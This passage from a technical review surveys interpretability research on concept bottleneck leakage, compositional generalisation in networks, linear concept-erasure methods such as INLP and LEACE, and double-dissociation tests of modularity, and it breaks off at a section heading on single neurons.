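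Parisini and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. Leakage increased when λ was low and when concept units could take any value instead of only values between 0 and 1. Leaving out some concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear head on a task that needed a nonlinear one increased it in 7 of 9, because the encoder made up for what the head could not compute. Raising λ reduced leakage only up to a point and did not eliminate it. Parisini and colleagues recommend first training a flexible head on the true concepts. If that head performs poorly, the concept list is incomplete, and a model that isn't restricted to 0s and 1s will probably leak.

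### Robots with known concepts

In most real datasets, nobody knows whether the concept list is complete. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated pictures of 7,680 cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. The robots differ in nine body parts, and a known formula uses these parts to calculate the probability that a robot is a Glorp. Round heads, closed mouths and pointy feet, for example, raise that probability.

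The robots' feet come in ten designs, five pointy and five flat, but the training pictures contain only six of them. One model learned the concept that matters, pointy or flat. Another learned six separate concepts, one for each design in the training pictures, as annotators might if they did not know the formula. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried three automated sets of concepts. They then corrected the concepts for the robots whose predicted type seemed most likely to change after correction.

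| Concepts | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| From the formula | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Six foot designs instead of pointy or flat | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same, labelled by an image model | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by an image model | 74.2% | 68.4% |

An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%, so the bottleneck helped only with the right concepts. In the second row, the remaining errors mostly involved robots with unfamiliar feet. All six foot concepts are correctly false for these robots, so correcting concepts cannot provide information about whether the feet are pointy. Even with every concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

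In the last three rows, correct information makes a model worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's concept outputs with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. Rounding changes no answer and removes only the fine detail in the output. With concepts written by a language model, accuracy on the affected robots fell by 7.8 points, exactly as much as with the true answers. With concepts from the formula, using the model's own rounded answers did not change accuracy, while using the true answers raised it by 25 points. Replacing outputs with rounded answers is a direct test for leakage that needs no concept labels. Corrections also reduced accuracy in a test on real images. For 25 species of birds, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model with human labels from 40% to 71% but cut that of a model with automated labels from 85% to 45%, though this comparison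 used a single training run.

Skirzyński and colleagues also computed CTL and ICL for four designs trained on the six foot concepts, again with one run each.

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

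The energy-based model looks almost free of leakage only because it predicts the robot type directly from the image until somebody corrects a concept. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a model bases its decisions on the concepts.

In the concept embedding model, the code can contain a concept that the network barely uses. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on robots with unfamiliar feet, and it distinguished pointy from flat feet 99% of the time. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet scored between 30% and 90% on unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The code contained the information about unfamiliar feet, but often in a form that a probe trained on familiar feet could not use.

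A second benchmark shows when known concepts help most. The task is to check a completed Sudoku board, and the 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block is valid. At a required accuracy of 99%, a standard concept bottleneck model was confident enough to judge 80% of the boards by itself, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. With blurrier images, the bottleneck model's share fell to 59%. Small errors add up when a decision depends on many concepts. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards contain at least one error; at a 3% error rate, 56% do.

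### Unseen combinations

A main reason for wanting separate concept representations is the hope that a network can recombine the concepts. A network that has seen red squares and blue circles should then be able to handle a blue square. This is hard to test when the network must also learn the separate representations, because a failure could come from learning them or from recombining them.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, removed the first step by supplying a perfectly separated code. Their network receives two coordinates, x and y, through separate input units and has to draw a blurry spot at that position. The brightness of pixel (i, j) is proportional to

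exp(−(i − x)²/2w²) × exp(−(j − y)²/2w²),

where w is the width of the spot. The training images leave out every spot in a square region, either in the centre or in a corner. The network still sees every value of x and every value of y, but not all the combinations.

The network failed in the missing region. When given coordinates there, it typically drew several spots elsewhere, at positions that matched the target x or the target y. It had apparently memorised the training images and was adding together those that shared one coordinate with the target. The same failure occurred with several ways of encoding the coordinates and with two types of network.

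Liang and colleagues compared how each layer's code changes when x moves slightly with how it changes when y moves slightly. Their factorisation score is 1 if the two changes are at right angles and 0.5 if they are identical. The score declined in deeper layers, as the network mixed the coordinates it had received separately while generating the image. The code became especially distorted in the missing region.

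Two changes fixed this. The first changed the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y had its own image-sized grid of weights, and training penalised complicated patterns in those grids. The grids then developed stripes, a vertical one for each x and a horizontal one for each y, and the network could place spots in the missing region. Without the penalties, the same architecture failed.

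Liang and colleagues' second change was to add pictures of single stripes to the training data, each showing one coordinate and leaving the other unspecified. When given a new pair of coordinates, a network trained only on stripes drew two crossing stripes. Adding a few spots from outside the missing region taught it to draw only the intersection. This fits the formula above, in which a spot is a vertical stripe multiplied by a horizontal one. For images N pixels wide, the data needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly with N³ when the network trained on spots alone, but only in proportion to N when the training data included stripes.

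Both solutions make the network represent each factor separately as an image, not only as an abstract code. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far this extends beyond spots. A picture can show a horizontal position without a vertical one, but it is hard to draw a colour without giving it some shape.

Earlier results on recombination were mixed. Montero and colleagues found in 2021 and 2022 that a network's ability to combine factors in new ways had little to do with how well it separated them, and Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022. But in the study that introduced Ada-GVAE, Locatello and colleagues found that separation helped. They trained classifiers on codes from images in which one factor was fixed, such as images of only red objects, and tested them on objects of other colours. Classifiers tended to do better with more separated codes, though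 they still lost some accuracy compared with an ordinary test.

These findings are compatible. The encoder in the Ada-GVAE study had already been trained on unlabelled pairs that included objects of every colour, so the new colours were new only to the classifier. A shape classifier can handle them by ignoring the colour unit. The spot-drawing network had not been trained on the missing combinations in any form, and it had to use both coordinates together. A separated code makes it easier to ignore a factor, but later layers still have to learn to combine factors.

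## Removing one concept to see whether the others survive

Researchers can delete a concept from a network's representation and see what else changes, which tests both whether the representation keeps that concept separate from others and whether the network uses it. Lovering and Pavlick ran the clearest such test, on synthetic pictures. By most of their measures, the networks kept concepts separate, but deleting a concept did not stop a classifier from using it. Later research on deletion methods suggests that the method may explain this result.

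### Eighteen made-up words

The pictures show shapes in one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring). The shapes are rectangles, ovals or polygons, and their edges are clean or fuzzy. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with 1,000 training pictures and a made-up name. A "dax" has clean ovals in a horizontal layout. A "blick" differs from a dax only in shape, and a "slup" only in layout. In a second version of the dataset, each class also has its own colour, which appears in 90%, 99% or 100% of its training pictures.

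The classes are hard for people to tell apart. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to name new pictures. The majority answer was correct 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. People often confused clean edges with fuzzy ones.

The researchers used three of the five networks pretrained, without further training: a residual network trained on ImageNet photographs, and a residual network and a vision transformer from CLIP, both trained on captioned images. They trained the other two, a residual network and a small convolutional network, from random weights to classify the 18 classes. They also trained linear classifiers on each network's output code, one to predict the class and others to probe for layout, shape and stroke (the type of edge).

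Lovering and Pavlick trained the probes on some classes and tested them on others. They divided the classes into slices, whose members differ in only one concept. Dax, slup and "surp", for example, differ only in layout. In the harder setting, they trained a probe on a single slice, so every horizontal picture in its training data might be a dax. In the easier setting, they trained it on all slices but one, which for layout means 15 classes for training and 3 for testing. A layout slice contains every layout, so withholding the whole slice avoids the correlation that withholding a single combination would create.

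### Four tests

In 1998, Fodor set five conditions for concepts: they act as mental causes and effects, they apply to things in the world, they are constituents of thoughts and of one another, many of them are learned, and people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick combined application and sharing into one test and split constituency into two tests. They did not test learning, since hardly anyone doubts that networks learn.

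| Test | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The classifier names the class correctly when one concept changes and all else stays the same | About 98% correct |
| Same type across contexts | A probe recognises its concept in unseen classes | About 75% correct after one slice, higher after all but one |
| Modular | After a deletion, the probe for the deleted concept falls to chance and the other probes stay accurate | Largely passed |
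| Causal | After a deletion, the classifier can no longer tell apart classes that differ in the deleted concept, but still distinguishes the rest | Every network failed |

Chance is 33% for layout and shape and 50% for stroke. The researchers counted anything above 75% as accurate, a threshold they call arbitrary.

For the grounding test, Lovering and Pavlick drew 1,000 arrangements of positions and sizes, each in all 18 versions. When colour had matched the class in 99% of training pictures, the pretrained networks were still about 75% accurate on pictures where it no longer did. Even when colour had always matched the class in training, the networks classified by shape rather than colour about half the time. Lovering and Pavlick point out that losing accuracy on this test does not show that a network lacks concepts, because a program with an explicit symbol for each concept could also learn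 to expect a dax to be red and then misname a blue one.

Modularity was less clear-cut than the table suggests. In the one-slice setting, deleting one concept sometimes damaged the others. In the CLIP vision transformer, layout accuracy after deletion was slightly above chance in that setting and far below chance in the easier one. The researchers counted below-chance scores as a pass, which is lenient because if a probe scores far below chance, its output still depends on layout.

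For the causal test, they deleted one concept from the code and passed the edited code to the classifier that names the classes. The classifier's accuracy on the deleted concept stayed far above chance in all five networks, on both seen and unseen classes. If deleting layout, for example, had removed all information about it, the classifier would still have been able to tell a dax from a blick but not from a slup.

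### Explanations for the causal failure

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the classifier uses a different part of the network's representation than the probes do. The network might represent "oval" and "horizontal" separately and also have a third symbol for "horizontal oval". If the classifier relied on the combined symbol, deleting "oval" alone would not affect it. They also consider the possibility that the deletion failed.

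Another hypothesis is that the network uses the simple concepts in earlier layers and combines them into a class by the final layer. To explore this, the researchers trained probes and a new class classifier at each layer. If the classifier depends on the concepts the probes detect, it should be right about as often as all the probes are right at once. For example, if the probes for layout, shape and stroke are right 90%, 80% and 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right for about 65% of pictures. The accuracies roughly matched, and the networks recognised classes only after recognising the concepts that make them up.

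The classifier should also make the same mistakes as the probes. If the shape probe labels the ovals in a dax as rectangles, the classifier should output "blick". But for most networks, the two sets of predictions had little in common until the final layer. This does not refute the hypothesis, because a probe and a classifier that both lack information about shape may make different arbitrary predictions. The analysis also involved no deletion, so even perfect agreement would have been weak evidence of cause and effect.

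### Nullspace projection on the mixed code

The deletion method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender from representations of text.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the code.
2. Project every code onto the space perpendicular to the classifier's weights, so that this classifier has nothing to read.
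3. Train a new classifier on the projected codes and repeat.
4. Stop when no new linear classifier does better than guessing.

The mixed code from earlier sections, with u₁ = s + 0.5c and u₂ = 0.5s + c, shows what can go wrong. Shape s and colour c are plain numbers here, so a regression takes the place of the classifier. Its weights for shape are (4/3, −2/3), which point in the same direction as (2, −1). The perpendicular direction is (1, 2), and a code's position along it is proportional to

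u₁ + 2u₂ = 2s + 2.5c.

This still has a correlation of 2/√(2² + 2.5²) = 0.62 with shape. A new regression can recover 39% of the variance in shape, so the method takes another step and deletes the only remaining direction, which removes colour as well.

With the clean code (s, c), the method needs one step and leaves colour untouched. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. They take a code that holds the concept in one direction and mix it in a way that loses no information, which raises the number of steps from one to two, although a single well-chosen deletion would still be enough. In simulations with large samples, the unmixed code took one step in all 20 runs, and each mixed version took at least two in all 20. A count of this kind therefore depends partly on how the code mixes its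 concepts. This applies to Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions in word representations.

Lovering and Pavlick report only the first step, and one step on the mixed code gives a pattern much like theirs. The code becomes (0.4s + 0.5c, 0.8s + c). The original shape probe returns 0 for every picture, and the original colour probe returns 0.8s + c, whose correlation with colour is 0.78. Judged by these probes, shape has gone and colour has mostly survived. But a classifier that took shape from u₁ would still find some of it, because the correlation between u₁ and shape has fallen only from 0.89 to 0.62. The code therefore does fairly well on modularity but fails on causality, even though the classifier was using shape. A second step would ruin both concepts. When Lovering and Pavlick tried more steps, accuracy fell for every concept.

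### Removing covariance instead

INLP deletes the direction that a probe uses to read shape, but in the mixed code the direction to delete is (1, 0.5), along which the code moves when shape changes. For a concept with two values, this direction runs from one class average to the other. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested a single projection along it in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). The projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 steps of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

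Belrose and colleagues developed this idea further in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. They proved that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average code. This is equivalent to zero covariance between each unit and the concept. Many edits meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the codes least, measured by average squared distance. For a code x, it computes

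x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]),

where W rescales the code so that its units are uncorrelated with variance 1, P projects onto the directions that covary with the concept after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The same formula works for a continuous concept if the probe is a least-squares regression.

In the mixed code, the two units have covariances of 1 and 0.5 with shape. Rescaling happens to turn the code back into (s, c), where shape and colour are at right angles. Deleting shape gives (0, c), and undoing the rescaling gives (0.5c, c), which is the code the network would have produced for the same colour and s = 0.

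| Deletion | Remaining code | Shape variance recoverable | Colour variance recoverable | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (s + 0.5c, 0.5s + c) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| INLP, one step | (0.4s + 0.5c, 0.8s + c) | 39% | 61% | 0.45 |
| INLP, two steps | (0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Perpendicular projection, deleting (1, 0.5) | (−0.3c, 0.6c) | 0% | 100% | 2.05 |
| LEACE | (0.5c, c) | 0% | 100% | 1.25 |

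The difference between the perpendicular projection and LEACE matters for a network that has already learned to read the code. If the network reads colour from u₂, it still gets c after LEACE but gets 0.6c after the perpendicular projection.

When two concepts are correlated in the data, erasing one with LEACE also erases the part of the other that it predicts. If shape and colour have a correlation of 0.8, removing all covariance with shape leaves (0.5(c − 0.8s), c − 0.8s), from which a probe can recover only 36% of the variance in colour. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a variant, SPLICE, that also keeps the code's covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. They prove that choosing SPLICE over LEACE makes no difference if researchers then retrain an unregularised linear classifier on the edited codes,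 because both methods delete the same directions. The choice can matter when the network stays fixed, as it must in a test of what the network uses.

Neither method removes information that only a nonlinear classifier can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 steps of INLP on word representations, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still reached 85%. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) targets nonlinear information by using a classifier to guide small edits to the codes, keeping each edit within the range that natural inputs produce. Its best version outperformed earlier methods for nonlinear erasure across 119 settings in text and vision.

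### Did the networks fail, or the tool?

The choice of removal method can change the conclusion about the same network. To remove parts of speech from BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 steps, and a classifier could still do better than always choosing the most common part of speech. LEACE needed only 17 dimensions. INLP had its largest effect on BERT's word predictions at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods would suggest different answers about where the model mainly uses parts of speech.

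Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how thoroughly such edits work. They edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then checked the result with separately trained probes. At its most reliable setting, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness, where 1 would mean that the probes found no trace of the original value. AlterRep, using the same classifiers, scored 1.00. It pushes the representation across the classifiers' boundaries, so that a singular subject looks plural, whereas INLP deletes the information the classifiers read. A strong push can outweigh leftover information without removing it, so the two scores are not quite comparable. Even so, INLP left a lot of information behind, which would make a network wrongly fail the causal test.

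INLP can also produce the opposite error. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* describes a classifier that detects number words in synthetic sentences and ignores sentence length, so deleting length should not have affected it. But its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and it fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. When the two were correlated, stopping as soon as accuracy dropped left a classifier that depended on length more than before. The mixed code shows how this can happen. After one step, the colour probe returns 0.8s + c, so trying to delete shape has added shape to the colour reading.

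Some evidence also suggests that probes and behaviour rely on different parts of a network's representation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe for truthfulness in a language model and finds that the features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Features chosen partly by their activity changed the answers nearly three times as often.

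Repeating the causal test with LEACE would help to distinguish an incomplete deletion from a combined symbol. Suppose a code has only one unit for each of the eight simple concepts. Once LEACE has deleted shape, the classifier can tell a dax from a blick only at chance. Now suppose the code also has 18 class units, each of which is 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. After the same deletion, no linear probe trained in the usual way can predict shape better than chance. But the dax unit is still 0.89 for a dax, and no other class unit exceeds 0.06, so a classifier that uses these units could name every picture correctly. If accuracy on shape fell to chance with LEACE, the original failure would therefore probably have come from INLP. If it stayed high, a combined symbol would become more plausible.

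Even a perfect deletion is hard to interpret, because every picture of shapes has a layout. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses LEACE only on a disease dataset, where a symptom can be absent, and treats erasure as ill-defined for concepts such as gender and occupation that switch between two positive values. Canby and colleagues make a similar point about grammatical number. Deleting layout gives the classifier an average of horizontal, vertical and ring, which corresponds to no picture. A better test would be to replace the layout part of a dax's code with that of a slup and see whether the classifier outputs "slup". The synthetic pictures suit this test because the program can draw both versions and supply the correct code for comparison.

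The layer at which researchers intervene also affects the result. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) compared how image classifiers process a picture with and without a visual cue, such as the background. At one layer at a time, they replaced the code at the cue's location with the code from the cue-free picture. This largely undid the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, because the cue's influence had spread. These experiments tested locations in an image rather than directions in a code. Still, Lovering and Pavlick deleted concepts only from the final output, so they could have missed concepts that the network used in earlier layers.

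Pavlick's group later tried deletion without probes in *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023). They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures, where the other three each showed one shape inside another and touching it. They then searched for a set of weights that handled only "inside" or only "touching" and switched it off, which often harmed one ability more than the other. In networks trained on number and contact, contact depended on a small separate set of weights, but number was more spread out. These results make it hard to treat the earlier causal failure as a general fact about neural networks. INLP's incomplete removal of concepts could have caused that failure by itself, though the published results don't rule out a combined symbol.

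### Is Fodor the right standard?

Lovering and Pavlick assume for the sake of argument that Fodor's theory of concepts is right, and ask only whether networks fit it. The theory has many critics, and a network that fails its conditions might still have perfectly good concepts of another kind. Lovering and Pavlick do not claim that the theory should be the standard for language technology. They chose conditions that they consider fairly uncontroversial and that would carry over to rival theories, such as those that treat concepts as parts of a causal model. They ultimately care about whether networks resemble people, but they treat that as a separate question.

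The reply is convincing for grounding and causality, which almost any theory of concepts would require in some form. Modularity is more disputed, because some philosophers hold that a concept's content depends on its relations to other concepts. If they are right, deleting one concept should disturb the others. The researchers acknowledge this debate and say they followed Fodor's assumptions.

The conditions are also easier to meet than those of Fodor's full theory. Every class in the dataset is a simple conjunction, so a network could pass all four tests by storing an unordered list such as "oval, horizontal, clean". Such a list could not distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", which contain the same concepts in different roles. Lovering and Pavlick accept this limit and describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient.

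## Whether modules lie in neurons, weights or subspaces

A deletion test can remove single units, weights or directions in a network's representation. Lovering and Pavlick deleted directions, and Pavlick's group later switched off weights. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, because every unit may take part in two functions that still use separate weights or subspaces.

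### Double dissociation

Suppose silencing some units lowers a network's accuracy on shape from 90% to 60% but leaves its accuracy on colour at 90%. Those units might be a shape module, or shape might just be the harder task, which almost any damage would affect first. Now suppose silencing a second group of units lowers accuracy on colour and spares shape. Shape can't be both more and less fragile than colour, so the two functions must depend on partly separate machinery. Neuroscientists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

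Researchers often measure selectivity instead, meaning how much more a neuron responds during one task than during another. Saha and colleagues measure the effects of damage directly, with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(Δ₁, Δ₂) − max(δ₁, δ₂)).

Δ₁ is the accuracy lost on task 1 from deleting the part assigned to task 1, and δ₁ is the loss on task 1 from deleting the part assigned to task 2. Δ₂ and δ₂ are the same for task 2. If the intended losses (Δ₁ and Δ₂) are 30 and 40 percentage points and the side effects (δ₁ and δ₂) are 5 and 10, the index is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

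### Searching for a map

To find the parts, Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's code h by a square matrix Q and cut the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

The first block is for function A, the second is for function B, and the third holds everything else. To delete function A, they set its block, z_A, to zero, apply the inverse of Q to return to the original units, and run the rest of the network. They try three kinds of matrix for Q.

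- A permutation only reorders the units, so it succeeds if the two functions use different units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the code and preserves all lengths and angles.
- A general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the code. A limit on its condition number, the largest stretch divided by the smallest, keeps it from doing so without bound.

Each kind includes the one before it, so the most restricted kind that works shows how the network arranges the two functions.

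Training depends on the network. For recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, a linear readout of z_A has to give the right answers to task A, and a readout of z_B the right answers to task B. This objective doesn't reward lowering accuracy, but the search still favours deletions that lower it, because every 100 rounds of training the researchers measure how much the deletions reduce accuracy on the intended tasks and keep the version with the largest total drop. The reported index, however, comes from new trials.

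For ready-made vision and language models, the researchers use minimal pairs. To train the content block, for example, they pair each picture x with a picture x⁺ of the same scene in another style and minimise the average of

−log [exp(sim(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, x⁻)/τ)],

where sim is the similarity of two pictures within the block, x⁻ stands for the other pictures and τ is a constant. This pulls the two versions of a scene together and pushes other pictures away. The style block gets the same treatment with different scenes in the same style.

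### Why a rotation can fail

Separating shape from colour in the mixed code, where u₁ = s + 0.5c and u₂ = 0.5s + c, requires stretching as well as rotation. A coordinate that contains only shape has to weight the units in the proportions (2, −1), since 2u₁ − u₂ = 1.5s, and one that contains only colour has to weight them in the proportions (−1, 2). These two directions are 143 degrees apart, but a rotation only produces coordinates at right angles.

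If the researcher rotates the code so that the first coordinate lies along (2, −1) and the second along (1, 2), deleting the second coordinate removes colour and leaves shape intact. But deleting the first is the same edit as one step of INLP, which leaves traces of shape and damages colour. The rotation therefore doesn't give a double dissociation, which requires a clean deletion for each concept.

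A general matrix can use both directions at once, making its two coordinates exactly s and c. Setting the s coordinate to zero and mapping back gives (0.5c, c), the same code that LEACE produced. The matrix has a condition number of 3, meaning that its largest stretch is three times its smallest.

### Recurrent networks

In 2019, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained recurrent networks on a set of simple cognitive tasks. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of these tasks and tried to separate two that have little in common. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

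The result depended on the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. Softplus outputs values close to zero for strongly negative inputs, whereas tanh outputs values between −1 and 1. A unit counted as specialised if its activity varied at least three times as much during one task as during the other. In softplus networks, 74% of units were specialised, compared with 30% in tanh networks.

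| Parts deleted | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units, chosen by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better grouping of the tanh units raised their index only to 0.08. Yang and colleagues concluded from selectivity that tanh networks lack modules, but the last two rows contradict that conclusion.

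These values are closer to the maximum than they look, because the index can hardly exceed 0.8 if deletion reduces a network to guessing. The researchers count a response as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses are right 20% of the time, while the intact networks are right more than 95% of the time. A value of 0.73 is therefore close to a complete separation, and 0.47 is well over half of one. The search is also imperfect. In the softplus column, the best general map found did slightly worse than the rotation, even though general maps include all rotations. A low index may therefore mean only that the search failed.

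A second experiment used ten tanh networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal that indicates which of the two to report. General linear maps separated motion from colour, but groups of units and rotations did not, at any subspace size the researchers tried.

| Part deleted | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
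| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| The rest | 72% | 72% |

These averages give an index of about 0.28. With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, so the index has a ceiling of about 0.37. The last row shows that both tasks also depend on something in the remainder, which suggests that the two modules are not fully self-contained.

In the same networks, a probe could read information from directions that the networks hardly used. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence with an R² of 0.77, and another predicted the strength of the colour evidence with an R² of 0.76. Deleting either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The separation between the tasks became stronger as the researchers enlarged the subspaces to about 15 dimensions, which suggests that the networks spread each computation over many directions.

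### Pictures and sentences

For vision models, Saha and colleagues redrew each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, giving 640,000 training pictures. They tested the maps on another 100 photographs in 100 new styles, so every test picture had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. For each test picture, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many matched it in content or style.

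In Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, a picture's neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 7.2 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did.

| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering of units | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| General linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other vision models showed the same pattern. The exceptions were residual networks, whose ratios stayed below 1.3 even with a general map, possibly because they encode style in a form that no linear map can isolate.

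For language models, the researchers trained maps to separate syntax from meaning. For each of 3,900 pairs of paraphrases, a language model wrote a sentence with the same grammar but different words. The researchers then tested the maps on 627 other sentences, each with 70 paraphrases and 70 grammatical matches. The scores below show how much better the intended subspace was than the other one at finding the right nearest neighbour. The syntax score of 0.94 means that the meaning subspace found the grammatical match only 6% as often as the syntax subspace did.

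| Model | Reordering (syntax, meaning) | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.95, 0.56 | 0.98, 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.94, 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.95, 0.79 |

The paper's main language results are for Pythia 410M. Its text attributes them to GPT-2 XL, but the caption and the appendix both show that this is a mistake. In Pythia 410M, the general map separated meaning no better than the rotation did. All three models are very small by 2026 standards.

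For these picture and sentence results, the researchers looked up neighbours and deleted nothing. They showed that the information lies in different subspaces, but not that the models use it there, so none of the results is a double dissociation. They suggest deleting the content subspace to see whether a model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

What the syntax subspace detects is also uncertain. Two of the published grammatical matches are "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting". They share the words "through", "their" and "when" as well as a structure. A subspace that detected only such small words would do well on this test.

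### Does the map create the modules?

A general linear map can separate any two functions whose subspaces have no direction in common, however close those subspaces are. If each unit of a two-unit code contains its own factor plus ε times the other, a map that separates the factors must have a condition number of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is 3 for ε = 0.5 and 19 for ε = 0.9. Some of the maps for vision models had condition numbers of around 10,000, which in the two-unit code would be enough to separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart. A flexible enough map may therefore be able to produce modules from almost any code.

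Saha and colleagues answer this with several controls. In the networks with 11 tasks, they also tried to separate pairs of tasks that share a computation. The table gives the best result from any general linear map.

| Pair of tasks | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Little in common | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Same comparison, one with a delay | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Same comparison, one with a distractor to ignore | 0.05 | 0.00 |

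In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The random maps are a weak baseline, because a random direction in a 256-dimensional space is unlikely to matter much to either task. The overlapping tasks provide the best evidence, because the maps failed there even though they had real answers to learn from and as much freedom as before.

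For pictures, shuffling the labels reduced both ratios to about 1. In another control, the researchers tried and failed to separate the exact content of pictures of handwritten digits from the digit's category. This control is less informative because anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the digit, so no network could keep the category out of the content subspace.

None of their controls against this objection uses an untrained network, the baseline that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes. This matters little for the recurrent networks, since an untrained one has no accuracy to lose. It matters more for the vision models because colours and textures are present in the pixels, so an untrained model might also allow some separation of style from content.

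### Masks on single weights

Two functions can also share units without sharing weights. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) compares units to wires and locates the computation in the weights. The paper's method finds the weights that a trained network needs for one part of its task.

1. Freeze the trained weights and give each weight i a number lᵢ. The weight stays in the network with probability σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9.
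2. Draw a random mask from these probabilities, set the excluded weights to zero, and run the network on one subtask, such as addition.
3. Adjust the numbers lᵢ to reduce the error plus a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, which pushes out every weight that the subtask doesn't need.
4. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so a mask could assemble a subnetwork that the full network never relied on. Csordás and colleagues therefore also inverted the masks, removing the weights that a subtask needed and keeping the rest.

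They first tested specialisation in networks that add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, depending on an instruction. Both operations used the same input and output units, which encourages them to share weights, but they shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feedforward network kept only the weights for one operation, it tended to perform that operation whatever the instruction. An LSTM (a type of recurrent network) tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

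The second test examined whether networks reuse modules. The networks had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. An efficient network would use one adding module for both sums.

| Weights removed | Feedforward: a + b | Feedforward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
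| Those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights, which gave a clear double dissociation between two copies of the same function. A double dissociation can therefore show that two computations use different parts of a network without showing that the computations themselves differ. A researcher who found that one part of a network handled shape in the left half of a picture and another handled shape in the right half could easily mistake them for two concepts.

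Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether operations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. They argue that a network must route data to a module to reuse it, and that ordinary training doesn't favour keeping this routing separate from the computation. In a language task, they also found weights specific to particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed the other combinations. In image classifiers, they found weights that mattered for only one class.

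These networks are small and the study is from 2020, so it provides little evidence about current models. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick later ran a similar test, searching for weights that handle only "inside" or only "touching", and got mixed results.

### The dispute over single neurons

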